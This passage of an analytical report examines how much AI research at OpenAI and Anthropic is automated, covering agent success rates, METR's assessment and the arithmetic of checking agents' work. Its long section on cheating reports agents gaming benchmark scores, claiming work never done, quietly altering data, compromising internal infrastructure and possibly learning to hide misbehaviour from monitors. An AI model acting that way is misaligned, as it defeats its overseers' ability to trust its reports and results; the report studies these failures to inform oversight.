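The November figures weaken part of that reading, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Naam responded by calculating that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict.

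He finds that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as these lengths for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which works out to horizons of about nine hours and six hours. These horizons come from a rule of thumb, not from METR's measurements. The rule is that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Some of the gap could therefore come from the rule rather than the agents.

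The unit of time probably explains more of the gap, since METR counts the hours a newcomer would need. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such experts, its 16 minutes would equal up to 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap could shrink from 33 times to about three. The remaining gap is probably larger than that, because ten is the top of the range.

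There are good reasons for a gap to remain besides the vaguer instructions agents get in real work. A researcher's code may depend on undocumented systems, and the result has to satisfy her as well as pass a test. OpenAI had also locked down much of its research infrastructure after discovering in July that agents had compromised it, and the new restrictions may make agents fail at jobs they could otherwise do.

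Naam is right that forecasters shouldn't treat benchmark horizons as the length of real work they can hand to agents. His claim that real-world progress is much slower is less well supported, because it depends on the 80% level, where the horizons estimated from OpenAI's data are very short and a small change in the fitted curve changes them a lot. At the 50% level, OpenAI's agents are improving at close to the benchmark rate.

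### What researchers say agents are worth

OpenAI's researchers use agents far more than they did a few months ago, even though the agents fail at more than half of the longer jobs. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use rose from over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000. OpenAI doesn't pay customer prices for its own models, so the dollar figures measure use better than cost. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports.

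OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, a team indifferent to the headcount trade would produce as much with 60% of its people and the agents as with everyone and no agents, so each person would be about 1.7 times as productive. The true gain could be smaller, because large teams lose some time to coordination and losing 40% of the people may reduce output by less than 40%.

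In a separate poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae. But a researcher can prefer an agent that is less reliable than an engineer because it starts at once, works overnight and can try several things in parallel.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one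 person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's.

The figures of 1.7 and 12 differ partly because the questions differ. Someone thinking about the code she wrote this week may remember that an agent did in an hour what used to take her a day and a half. If she has to give up colleagues, she will also think about meetings, waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. OpenAI similarly says in its September report that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit progress.

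### Anthropic's index of automation

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates pieces of research work by how automated they are. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise. Anthropic estimates that less than 1% of its AI research and development was at this level in February and 26% in August.

Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might give too much credit to work done by a closely related model, particularly if it sees mainly the agent's own account. The increase from February to August is a little more reliable than the level in either month, because a rater that was equally generous in both would still show growth. The increase would be less reliable if Claude had become better at describing its work as independent, or if Anthropic had rated the two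 months with different models.

An agent could also lead a piece of work and get it wrong. It could choose the experiments, run them and write them up, only for a supervisor to reject the result. OpenAI's success rate and Anthropic's index measure different things, and neither company has published both measurements. If one did, outsiders could see whether the work that agents lead turns out as well as the work that people lead with agents' help.

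According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) His projection assumes that the remaining 74% is about as easy to hand over as the first 26%. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, and OpenAI's rates by kind of work suggest that the rest will be harder.

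### METR's examination of Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, after 11 weeks of access from 12 August to 29 October. Its researchers wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from speeding up further. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, spending on agents, internal surveys, and documents about autonomous research contributions. They also interviewed about 15 key staff and met often with the two people they considered best informed about the subject. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

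For its main measurement, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking its other evidence into account, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

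According to Infobae, Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of those models finished training between July and October. An outsider who looked only at released models would see less acceleration.

That also helps explain why Anthropic's statements had been more cautious. In September it said it saw no sustained doubling in its pace. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, as thezvi notes. METR's figure is just below 2, with an interval that extends down to 1.5, so the two accounts are compatible, though they leave very different impressions. METR was more critical of Anthropic's August public risk report, which it thinks understated the acceleration at the time, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating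 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI would be making its research roughly 1.6 times as fast. That is close to the gain implied by OpenAI's survey on headcount and far below the figure of 12 in Anthropic's polls. The match with OpenAI's survey is probably partly luck, since the 80% is a guess and the survey question was hypothetical.

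According to Naam, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis doesn't settle how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in every other kind of spending, such as staff. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which can be easier than moving ahead of them.

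METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were a quarter higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. On the other hand, METR thinks its figure could underestimate future speed-ups if automating more research tasks accelerates progress again.

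thezvi notes that METR's team had not anticipated the substantial acceleration it found, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Researchers can too easily find an effect they already believe in, but METR's researchers seem to have changed their minds. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

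Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and which findings depended on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Naam, who praises OpenAI for its openness, calls the cuts irresponsible.

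### Faster research with agents that often fail

Agents that fail half the time can still speed up a company's research a lot, as long as people catch the failures quickly. A researcher who gives four agents a job each and gets two good results still saves time if she can quickly tell which two are good. METR's findings suggest that this is roughly what is happening. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, rather than through fully autonomous contributions. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

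So a speed-up of 1.9 is weak evidence about how agents would perform without those people, because it could come from a few very reliable agents or from many unreliable ones with expert supervisors. Higher reliability would probably speed up research, because people would spend less time checking, but more agents, more computing power or better-chosen tasks could also speed it up.

OpenAI's figures show only a loose connection between its agents' success on tasks and the pace at which its models improve. The agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024, though even that difference is uncertain because the two indexes use different benchmarks. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI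 Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI disclosed in a separate post that its pre-training results had improved much faster in 2026, and attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. It found no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. The best evidence on whether Claude can work alone would be a record of how often its autonomous contributions held up when other researchers relied on them. Anthropic's September index measures how much work Claude leads, and its staff polls measure how much faster people feel they work, but neither measures how often Claude's contributions held up.

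## Cheating, false reports and unfinished work

Problems are much harder to spot when an agent hands over a finished file, a good score and a confident summary than when its run crashes. The agent may have raised its score without doing the work, reported results it doesn't have, stopped early or used a faulty method.

### Raising the score without doing the work

One of RE-Bench's seven problems asks the agent to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The score is the script's running time, and the finished model has to stay close to a reference model. The easiest way to get a good score is to copy the reference model and skip the training. METR reported in 2025 that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often cheated on RE-Bench, and that on this problem the rate was almost 100%. A software engineer later repeated the experiment, and o3 cheated in all 10 runs (*Reproducing METR's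 RE-Bench reward hacking results*).

The engineer then told o3 that it couldn't copy the reference model and had to train its own. This made no difference, so o3 probably hadn't misunderstood the task. Rewriting the request as a casual message from a colleague didn't help either. Adding a threat of disqualification for cheating cut the count to 3 of 10 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

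The shortcut in this problem is unusually obvious, so a rate near 100% is a poor guide to other work. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on three small machine-learning tasks with a shortcut hidden in the data. The agent predicts one column of a table and can check its score on a public test set as often as it likes. The shortcut doesn't work on a second test set, which the agent never sees.

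In one task, each row of data belongs to a user or something similar, such as a device. The value to predict is partly a pattern the agent can learn and partly an arbitrary amount fixed for each user. The training data and the public test set contain the same users, so an agent can look up a user's past average instead of relying on the pattern. This doesn't work on the hidden test set, which contains only new users.

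Each agent made 180 runs, and in half of them the instructions warned against shortcuts, including this kind of overlap. Two language models judged every run, and the table shows how often, averaged over their judgments, the final solution relied on a shortcut.

| Agent | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
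| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi K2.5's overall rate makes it look better than it is, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded any, the rate was 47%.

The agents in the first column arguably did what their instructions asked, which was to raise the public score, and looking up a user's average is a sensible method if the same users will appear again. The agents in the second column don't have that excuse, because they were warned and still used a shortcut more than half the time. Most of these runs were not oversights. For six of the seven agents, another model read the runs and found signs that the agent had recognised the problem in at least 88% of the cheating runs. Asking agents to assess the validity of each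 experiment as they logged it didn't lower the rate.

The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users and 72.5% on one with near-duplicate rows, but only 16.3% on a task whose labels were coin flips, where an honest agent should report that there is nothing to learn. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because agents often read the answers to the coin-flip test, but the judges counted this as cheating only if the final solution depended on it.

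Cheating has continued in newer models. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On METR's standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model, which makes its time horizon very uncertain. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

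*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) also found that models tried to cheat mostly on the hardest problems. It tested frontier models on software problems they hadn't seen, with answers they couldn't reach, and nearly every model tried to find the answers instead of working them out. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that leaked their answers. The pattern would also fit an agent that tries honest work first and looks for a shortcut only when that fails. Either way, cheating distorts the results most on the hard tasks that separate the best agents from the rest.

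### Numbers from the wrong experiment

MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark based on 201 topics from machine-learning workshops, found invented or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, cite this figure but doubt that invention is the main problem. They examined papers from *Into the Unknown*, a study in which only 21 of 135 submissions passed an integrity check, and traced 256 numbers from 18 of them back to the agents' files by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. The rest had no source.

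In the invented project on duplicate documents, an agent might report 91% accuracy for the model trained on cleaned data when the other model achieved that score. Claude Code made this kind of mistake in ResearchGym, where it reported the best scores from two versions of its image-matching method as the result of one version. Neither agent made up its scores, but readers of either paper would draw the wrong conclusion.

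Invented and misplaced numbers need different checks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the obvious automatic check, searching the agent's output for each number in the paper, accepts between 87% and 95% of misplaced numbers. A useful check has to establish which run produced each number.

Agents also claim to have done work that they never did. In total, 36 of the 90 submissions from the six OpenAI and Anthropic models in *Into the Unknown* included such a claim. Claude Fable 5's mistaken "41 of 41" check would mislead a reader in the same way. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World, reports "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

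These failures also happen in real use. In its May 2026 report, METR counted 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including by inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Work declared finished too early

RECLAIM, the replication benchmark, gives a rough rate for false claims of success. Agents claimed 128 successes, and at least 63 of them were wrong according to the grader. This minimum assumes that every success claimed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reported too few, was right.

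Some agents stop while they still have plenty of time to improve their work. According to a note on PostTrainBench's leaderboard, cited by Kirgis and colleagues, someone prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Its score therefore reflects what the agent did with a person keeping it going. Left alone overnight, the same agent might train a model for two hours instead of ten.

More reasoning seems to help. Kirgis and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning in trial runs before their shadow evaluations, and the agents skimmed the literature and handed in unreadable papers within a few days. With reasoning on, the agents read more and kept working until closer to the deadline.

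An early finish is easy to see, but it is harder to notice when an agent drops part of the job, as some did in *Into the Unknown*. If a researcher asks for five comparisons and gets a good report on three, she has to remember what she asked for to notice that two are missing. After a project of several days with dozens of planned experiments, she would need to check the report against the plan line by line.

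### Faulty methods

An agent can also do all the work, report it accurately and still be wrong. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faulty methods in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task so that neither system could have seen it before. The task is to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

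One experiment tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 on data in which 20% or 30% of the test labels had secretly been made wrong, so an honest method could be expected to score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in 7 of 40 runs, the system used only part of the data it had received or made up its own. The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of these runs. In its logs, Agent Laboratory gave faster training or prototyping as the reason, but it didn't disclose the change in either of its two affected papers. The AI Scientist v2 also failed to disclose it in some of its papers.

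Luo and colleagues then tested how each system chooses which result to report. They gave its selection step five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst by their scores on training and validation data. In the normal condition, the test scores followed the same order. In the reversed condition, they flipped the test scores, so the candidate with the worst validation score had the best test score. A sound procedure would ignore the test scores and choose the same candidate in both conditions.

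| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, normal | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, normal | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the worst candidate's test score looked good, The AI Scientist v2 chose it about half the time. Selecting by test score is equivalent to tuning a method on the test set, which inflates the reported score. This is a design fault, since the system shows test results to the step that selects a winner, and a developer could fix it by hiding the results from that step.

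The systems also chose their datasets badly. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best earlier score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets and mostly picked the first four on the list, regardless of which datasets they were.

Both systems used models that are now old, but newer agents make related mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe *InnovationEval* (Owen, 2026), in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, though their logs show they knew what they were doing. Once Owen removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

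Some agents in the shadow evaluations used weak baselines. The agent working on personas gave a rival method the same training budget as its own only after its AI reviewer scored the draft 3 out of 10, and the fairer comparison overturned the paper's main claim. In the paper on distribution shift, the AI reviewer objected that the agent had compared its method with its own rewritten versions of rival methods instead of their released code. An outside reviewing tool flagged that the results in one draft "hinge on n=1 cells", meaning that they depended on single runs.

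### Why expert-graded studies found little cheating

Kirgis and colleagues read the model's raw output and all the code from their shadow evaluations and found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up claims that their experiments didn't support. Seven of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to cherry-pick results, and four had expected them to misreport an experiment. In these evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often in METR's tests, wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported that its method hadn't worked.

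Differences in grading probably explain much of this contrast. A program that scores every attempt gives the agent a number to raise and shows at once whether a trick has worked. An expert who reads the paper after six days gives no such feedback. Training may strengthen the effect, because developers reward models for passing automatic tests, and a shortcut that passes gets the same reward as honest work. Training has presumably given models much less practice at deceiving a conference reviewer.

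But the shadow evaluations are too few to show that agents don't cheat on open-ended work. An agent that cheated at *BAITBENCH*'s rate of 57% would still complete two runs without cheating about 18% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues also defined reward hacking narrowly, counting only cases where an agent won a good review with an exciting but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking.

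*Into the Unknown*, a larger study, also found little sign of deliberate cheating. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that submissions almost never failed the checks for copied outside code, hard-coded results or training on test data. Most failures occurred because the paper didn't match the code or the recorded numbers. Agents seem less likely to cheat openly when they have no score to raise, but their reports are still often wrong.

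Benchmark scores assigned by a program are therefore likely to be too high unless someone has checked the runs, and the error is probably largest for difficult tasks. Expert grades are less vulnerable to this problem, but an expert who sees only the paper can't confirm that its numbers are right. False reports could also inflate OpenAI's success rates, because an AI classifier counts the successes.

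The contrast could disappear if developers start training agents on AI reviewers' verdicts, which Kirgis and colleagues suggest might work. A reviewer that reads only the paper would reward false reports as readily as true ones.

### How often readers catch the problem

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) states that if an agent invented every ablation study in its paper (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), a reviewer with only the text could not tell.

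Luo and colleagues tested how well a language model could detect four types of fault in research projects. For each type, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. When a fault rarely occurred naturally, they added it by editing the code and logs. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

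That is still not good enough to rely on. Suppose 20 out of 100 papers have a particular fault. With the paper alone, the model would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 35 sound papers. With the logs and code, it would catch about 16 and wrongly flag 24, so most of its warnings would still be false alarms. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a newer one would probably make better use of the logs. But even a newer model couldn't find an omitted experiment from the paper alone.

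People are good at tracing numbers to the runs that produced them when they have the files and enough time. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, two annotators independently labelled 48 numbers and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Tracing is slow, so the researchers also built a program that looks for each number's source run. It certifies a number only if the surrounding text identifies the source better than it identifies nearby decoys.

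People judged that 78 of the 85 numbers the program certified were traceable. However, it certified only about 23% of all the numbers, and most of the others were traceable too. The program would save a research group some work, but in a paper with 40 numbers, a person would still have to check about 31, of which roughly 18 to 22 would be traceable. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the traceable numbers, but also about three times as many misplaced ones.

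The pass rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions with another company's model in different software, twice as many passed as under the original judge. If the same ratio held for all 135, about 42 would pass instead of 21, and more than two-thirds would still fail. They also found at least one agent whose main results passed under the original judge although most of its numbers couldn't be traced.

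Reward hacking is easier to catch, provided the tester has a hidden test set. In *BAITBENCH*, the typical gap between public and hidden accuracy was 25 percentage points in runs that the judges called cheating and half a point in the others. The judges could see these scores, which helps explain why they agreed on about 94% of runs. For most real research, nobody has prepared a hidden test set. METR instead has people review flagged runs, so a cheating run that isn't flagged keeps its score.

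### Whether newer models do it less

False reports seem to be getting rarer. *Into the Unknown* found that 9 of 15 submissions by Claude Opus 4.8 claimed work that was never done, compared with 2 by Claude Opus 5.5, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller fall from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so it may have favoured OpenAI's models. That is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's lead because the second judge in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study ranked the companies in the same order, but 30 submissions are too few to rule it out.

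Reward hacking shows no such clear decline. GPT-5.6 Sol, released more than a year after o3, had the highest rate METR had detected, and Gui still found attempts in nearly every model in November 2026. METR warns that the rate also depends on prompts and task wording, so results from different tests don't establish a trend.

A fall in the rate of detected misbehaviour wouldn't prove that models had become more honest. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR says it could become more concerned, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts to hide misbehaviour. METR says that testing a model before release can't distinguish a more honest model from one that hides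 its cheating better, and that telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

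## What delegation without supervision would require

How reliable agents must be depends on whether a person checks all of their results before a research group uses them, only a sample, or none. Anthropic uses a finer scale, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, in August 2026 more than 90% of the company's AI research and development involved AI at least as a collaborator, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

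Most of the examples below use an agent that succeeds 46% of the time, OpenAI's October estimate for tasks that take a person two to four hours. Other values are assumptions unless a source is given.

### Checking every result

Suppose a researcher would need time T to do a job herself. She spends time s instructing an agent and time c checking its result, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Assume that her checks never miss a fault, that she does other work while the agent runs, and that she does the whole job herself if the agent fails. The job then takes her s + c + (1 − p)T on average, so her speed-up is

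T / (s + c + (1 − p)T)

If instructing and checking together take a fifth of T and p = 0.46, the speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.54), or about 1.35. A three-hour job takes her 36 minutes when the agent succeeds and 3 hours 36 minutes when it fails, an average of about 2 hours 13 minutes. A laboratory can therefore gain from agents that fail more than half the time, as long as its staff catch the failures.

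The table shows the speed-up for other assumed values.

| Time spent instructing and checking | Agent succeeds 20% of the time | 46% | 79% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of T | 1.11 | 1.56 | 3.23 | 10 |
| 20% of T | 1.00 | 1.35 | 2.44 | 5 |
| 50% of T | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.41 | 2 |

The agent saves time only if its chance of success, p, is greater than (s + c) / T, where s and c are the hours the researcher spends instructing it and checking its work, and T is the hours the job would take her. METR's curve gives Claude Mythos Preview about a 20% chance of finishing an 80-hour job, so instructing and checking would have to take less than 16 hours. That is little time to check two weeks of work, since she would have to read the code and logs as well as the report. The formula underestimates the benefit of delegating in one respect, because a failed attempt may leave her with code she can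 use.

The last column shows that checking limits the gain even from a perfect agent. If writing instructions and checking results still takes a fifth of the time the researcher once spent on the whole task, she can work at most five times as fast.

AI progress also depends on computing power, so it speeds up less than the researchers do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that researchers who are 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace. Both estimates fit a rule in which progress grows with productivity raised to the power of 0.39. By that rule, the 1.35-fold speed-up would make progress about 12% faster, and the fivefold limit would make it about 1.9 times as fast.

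METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about 1.9 times its old pace and would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. AI therefore makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is not far below what the fivefold limit allows. Under the formula, agents that often fail shouldn't produce a speedup this large, so Anthropic's researchers probably gain in ways the formula doesn't cover, such as running experiments that nobody would have had time to do by hand. But a company that wants to go much faster still has a strong reason to check its agents' work less.

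### Letting software do the checking

A verifier can take over the checking when success is easy to measure. If the verifier is never wrong and each attempt has an independent 46% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.54^4, or about 91%. The researcher instructs the agent once and can trust the result.

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates how much retrying helps. An agent that always fails the same jobs gains nothing from trying again, and o1-preview's extra attempts in MLE-bench helped much less than independent attempts would have.

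Most checks also miss some failures. Suppose the agent does 100 jobs and gets 46 right and 54 wrong, and a check catches 80% of the failures without rejecting any good work. The group then accepts the 46 correct results and about 11 wrong ones, so about 19% of the results it accepts are wrong, compared with 54% if it had no check.

| Check | Accepted results that are wrong, if the agent succeeds 46% of the time | 80% | 95% |
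|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 20% | 5% |
| Catches 80% of failures, rejects no good work | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| Catches 80% of failures, rejects 30% of good work | 25% | 7% | 1.5% |
| Catches 99% of failures, rejects no good work | 1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

The row with false alarms roughly matches how well a small 2025 model detected faults when it could see a project's logs and code. A better checker can partly make up for a worse agent, and vice versa. To cut the share of wrong results to 1%, a group could pair an agent that succeeds 95% of the time with a check that catches about 80% of failures, or the agent that succeeds 46% of the time with a check that catches about 99%.

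Retrying doesn't make up for an imperfect check. If the agent tries each job up to four times and stops when the check accepts a result, about 78 of 100 jobs end with a correct result, 18 with a wrong one and the rest with none. The wrong share of the accepted results is still 19%, because each new attempt is another chance for the check to accept a wrong result.

### Checking a sample

The researcher could check one result in five, chosen at random, and redo the failures she finds. If instructing the agent takes 5% of T and checking each one takes 15%, the 46% agent makes her about 5.3 times as fast, but about 43 of every 100 results are wrong. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time makes her about 12 times as fast, and fewer than one result in 100 is wrong. Sampling therefore makes sense only for an agent that is already reliable, or for work where a wrong result does little harm.

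A sample is more useful for finding out how reliable an agent is. If the agent's true failure rate were 5%, a check of 59 random results would have only a 5% chance of finding no failures. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, the researcher would need 299 checks in a row without a failure, which would take about 150 hours if each check took half an hour. The result would apply only to one agent doing one kind of job, and she would have to start again when a new model arrived a few months later. Pooling different jobs would make the sample larger but could hide poor performance on some of them, since OpenAI's success rates range from 25% for serving code to 79% for monitoring training runs.

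Anthropic already uses automated systems to select which of its agents' actions people check. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor examines each action before it happens and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month with over a billion decisions. Another automated system reviews the records afterwards and flags one or two per thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week go to people.

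This arrangement is a reasonable way to look for dangerous behaviour, because a destructive command tends to stand out from ordinary work. It would probably catch few research errors, because an agent that compares its method with a weak baseline issues the same kinds of command as one that chooses a strong baseline.

### Errors that build on each other

Without checks, an error in one result passes into all the work that depends on it. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each step needs the previous one to be right, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance that the whole project is right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step it is 82%, and a 90% chance for the whole project would require about 99.5% per step. The agent with the 46% success rate would get three such steps in a row right about 10% of the time.

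If the check that catches 80% of failures is run between steps, about 81% of the accepted results at each step are right. After ten steps, the chance that everything is right is only about 12%.

These figures assume that nobody ever finds an old error, but later work often exposes mistakes, for example when an experiment gives a result that makes no sense. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error into a sound project and a 20% chance of finding and repairing an existing error. Over many steps, the share of time the project is sound settles at about 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 80%. If the chance of repair were only 5%, it would settle at about 50%.

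An unsupervised agent doesn't need to be nearly perfect at every step if it is good at noticing mistakes and going back to fix them. Nobody has measured this ability well, and the existing evidence is not encouraging. In *Into the Unknown*, agents often noticed a problem but didn't return to fix it. A misjudged baseline is also harder to discover later than a crash, because the next experiment may look normal.

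Some errors do more harm than a wrong number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people could be more likely to lose control of AI systems that fully build their own successors. If an agent made a training mistake that gave the next model bad habits, that model might then be the one checking for mistakes. A research group would need much stronger evidence of reliability before delegating this kind of work than before asking an agent to speed up a script.

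### What OpenAI and Anthropic have set as thresholds

Neither company defines its goals or thresholds for automated research as a success rate. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards the automated researcher it wants by March 2028. OpenAI intends this researcher to work under human supervision, so an agent that often failed could still meet the goal if people checked its work.

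The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its safety thresholds, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps the company's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would. A model could reach this level even if researchers checked all its work. In the poll on a similar question, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

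The framework describes its Critical level, fully automated AI research, as either a superhuman research agent or a sustained pace at which a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Under the rule fitted to Todd's figures, progress five times as fast would require researchers to be about 60 times as productive. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that nobody could reach this pace while a person checked every result.

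Anthropic has also chosen a threshold based on speed. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring all of its internal AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the company's safety policy as a plan it can change at any time and doesn't think it binds Anthropic. That makes it more important for outsiders to check whether the company has reached its threshold.

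### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

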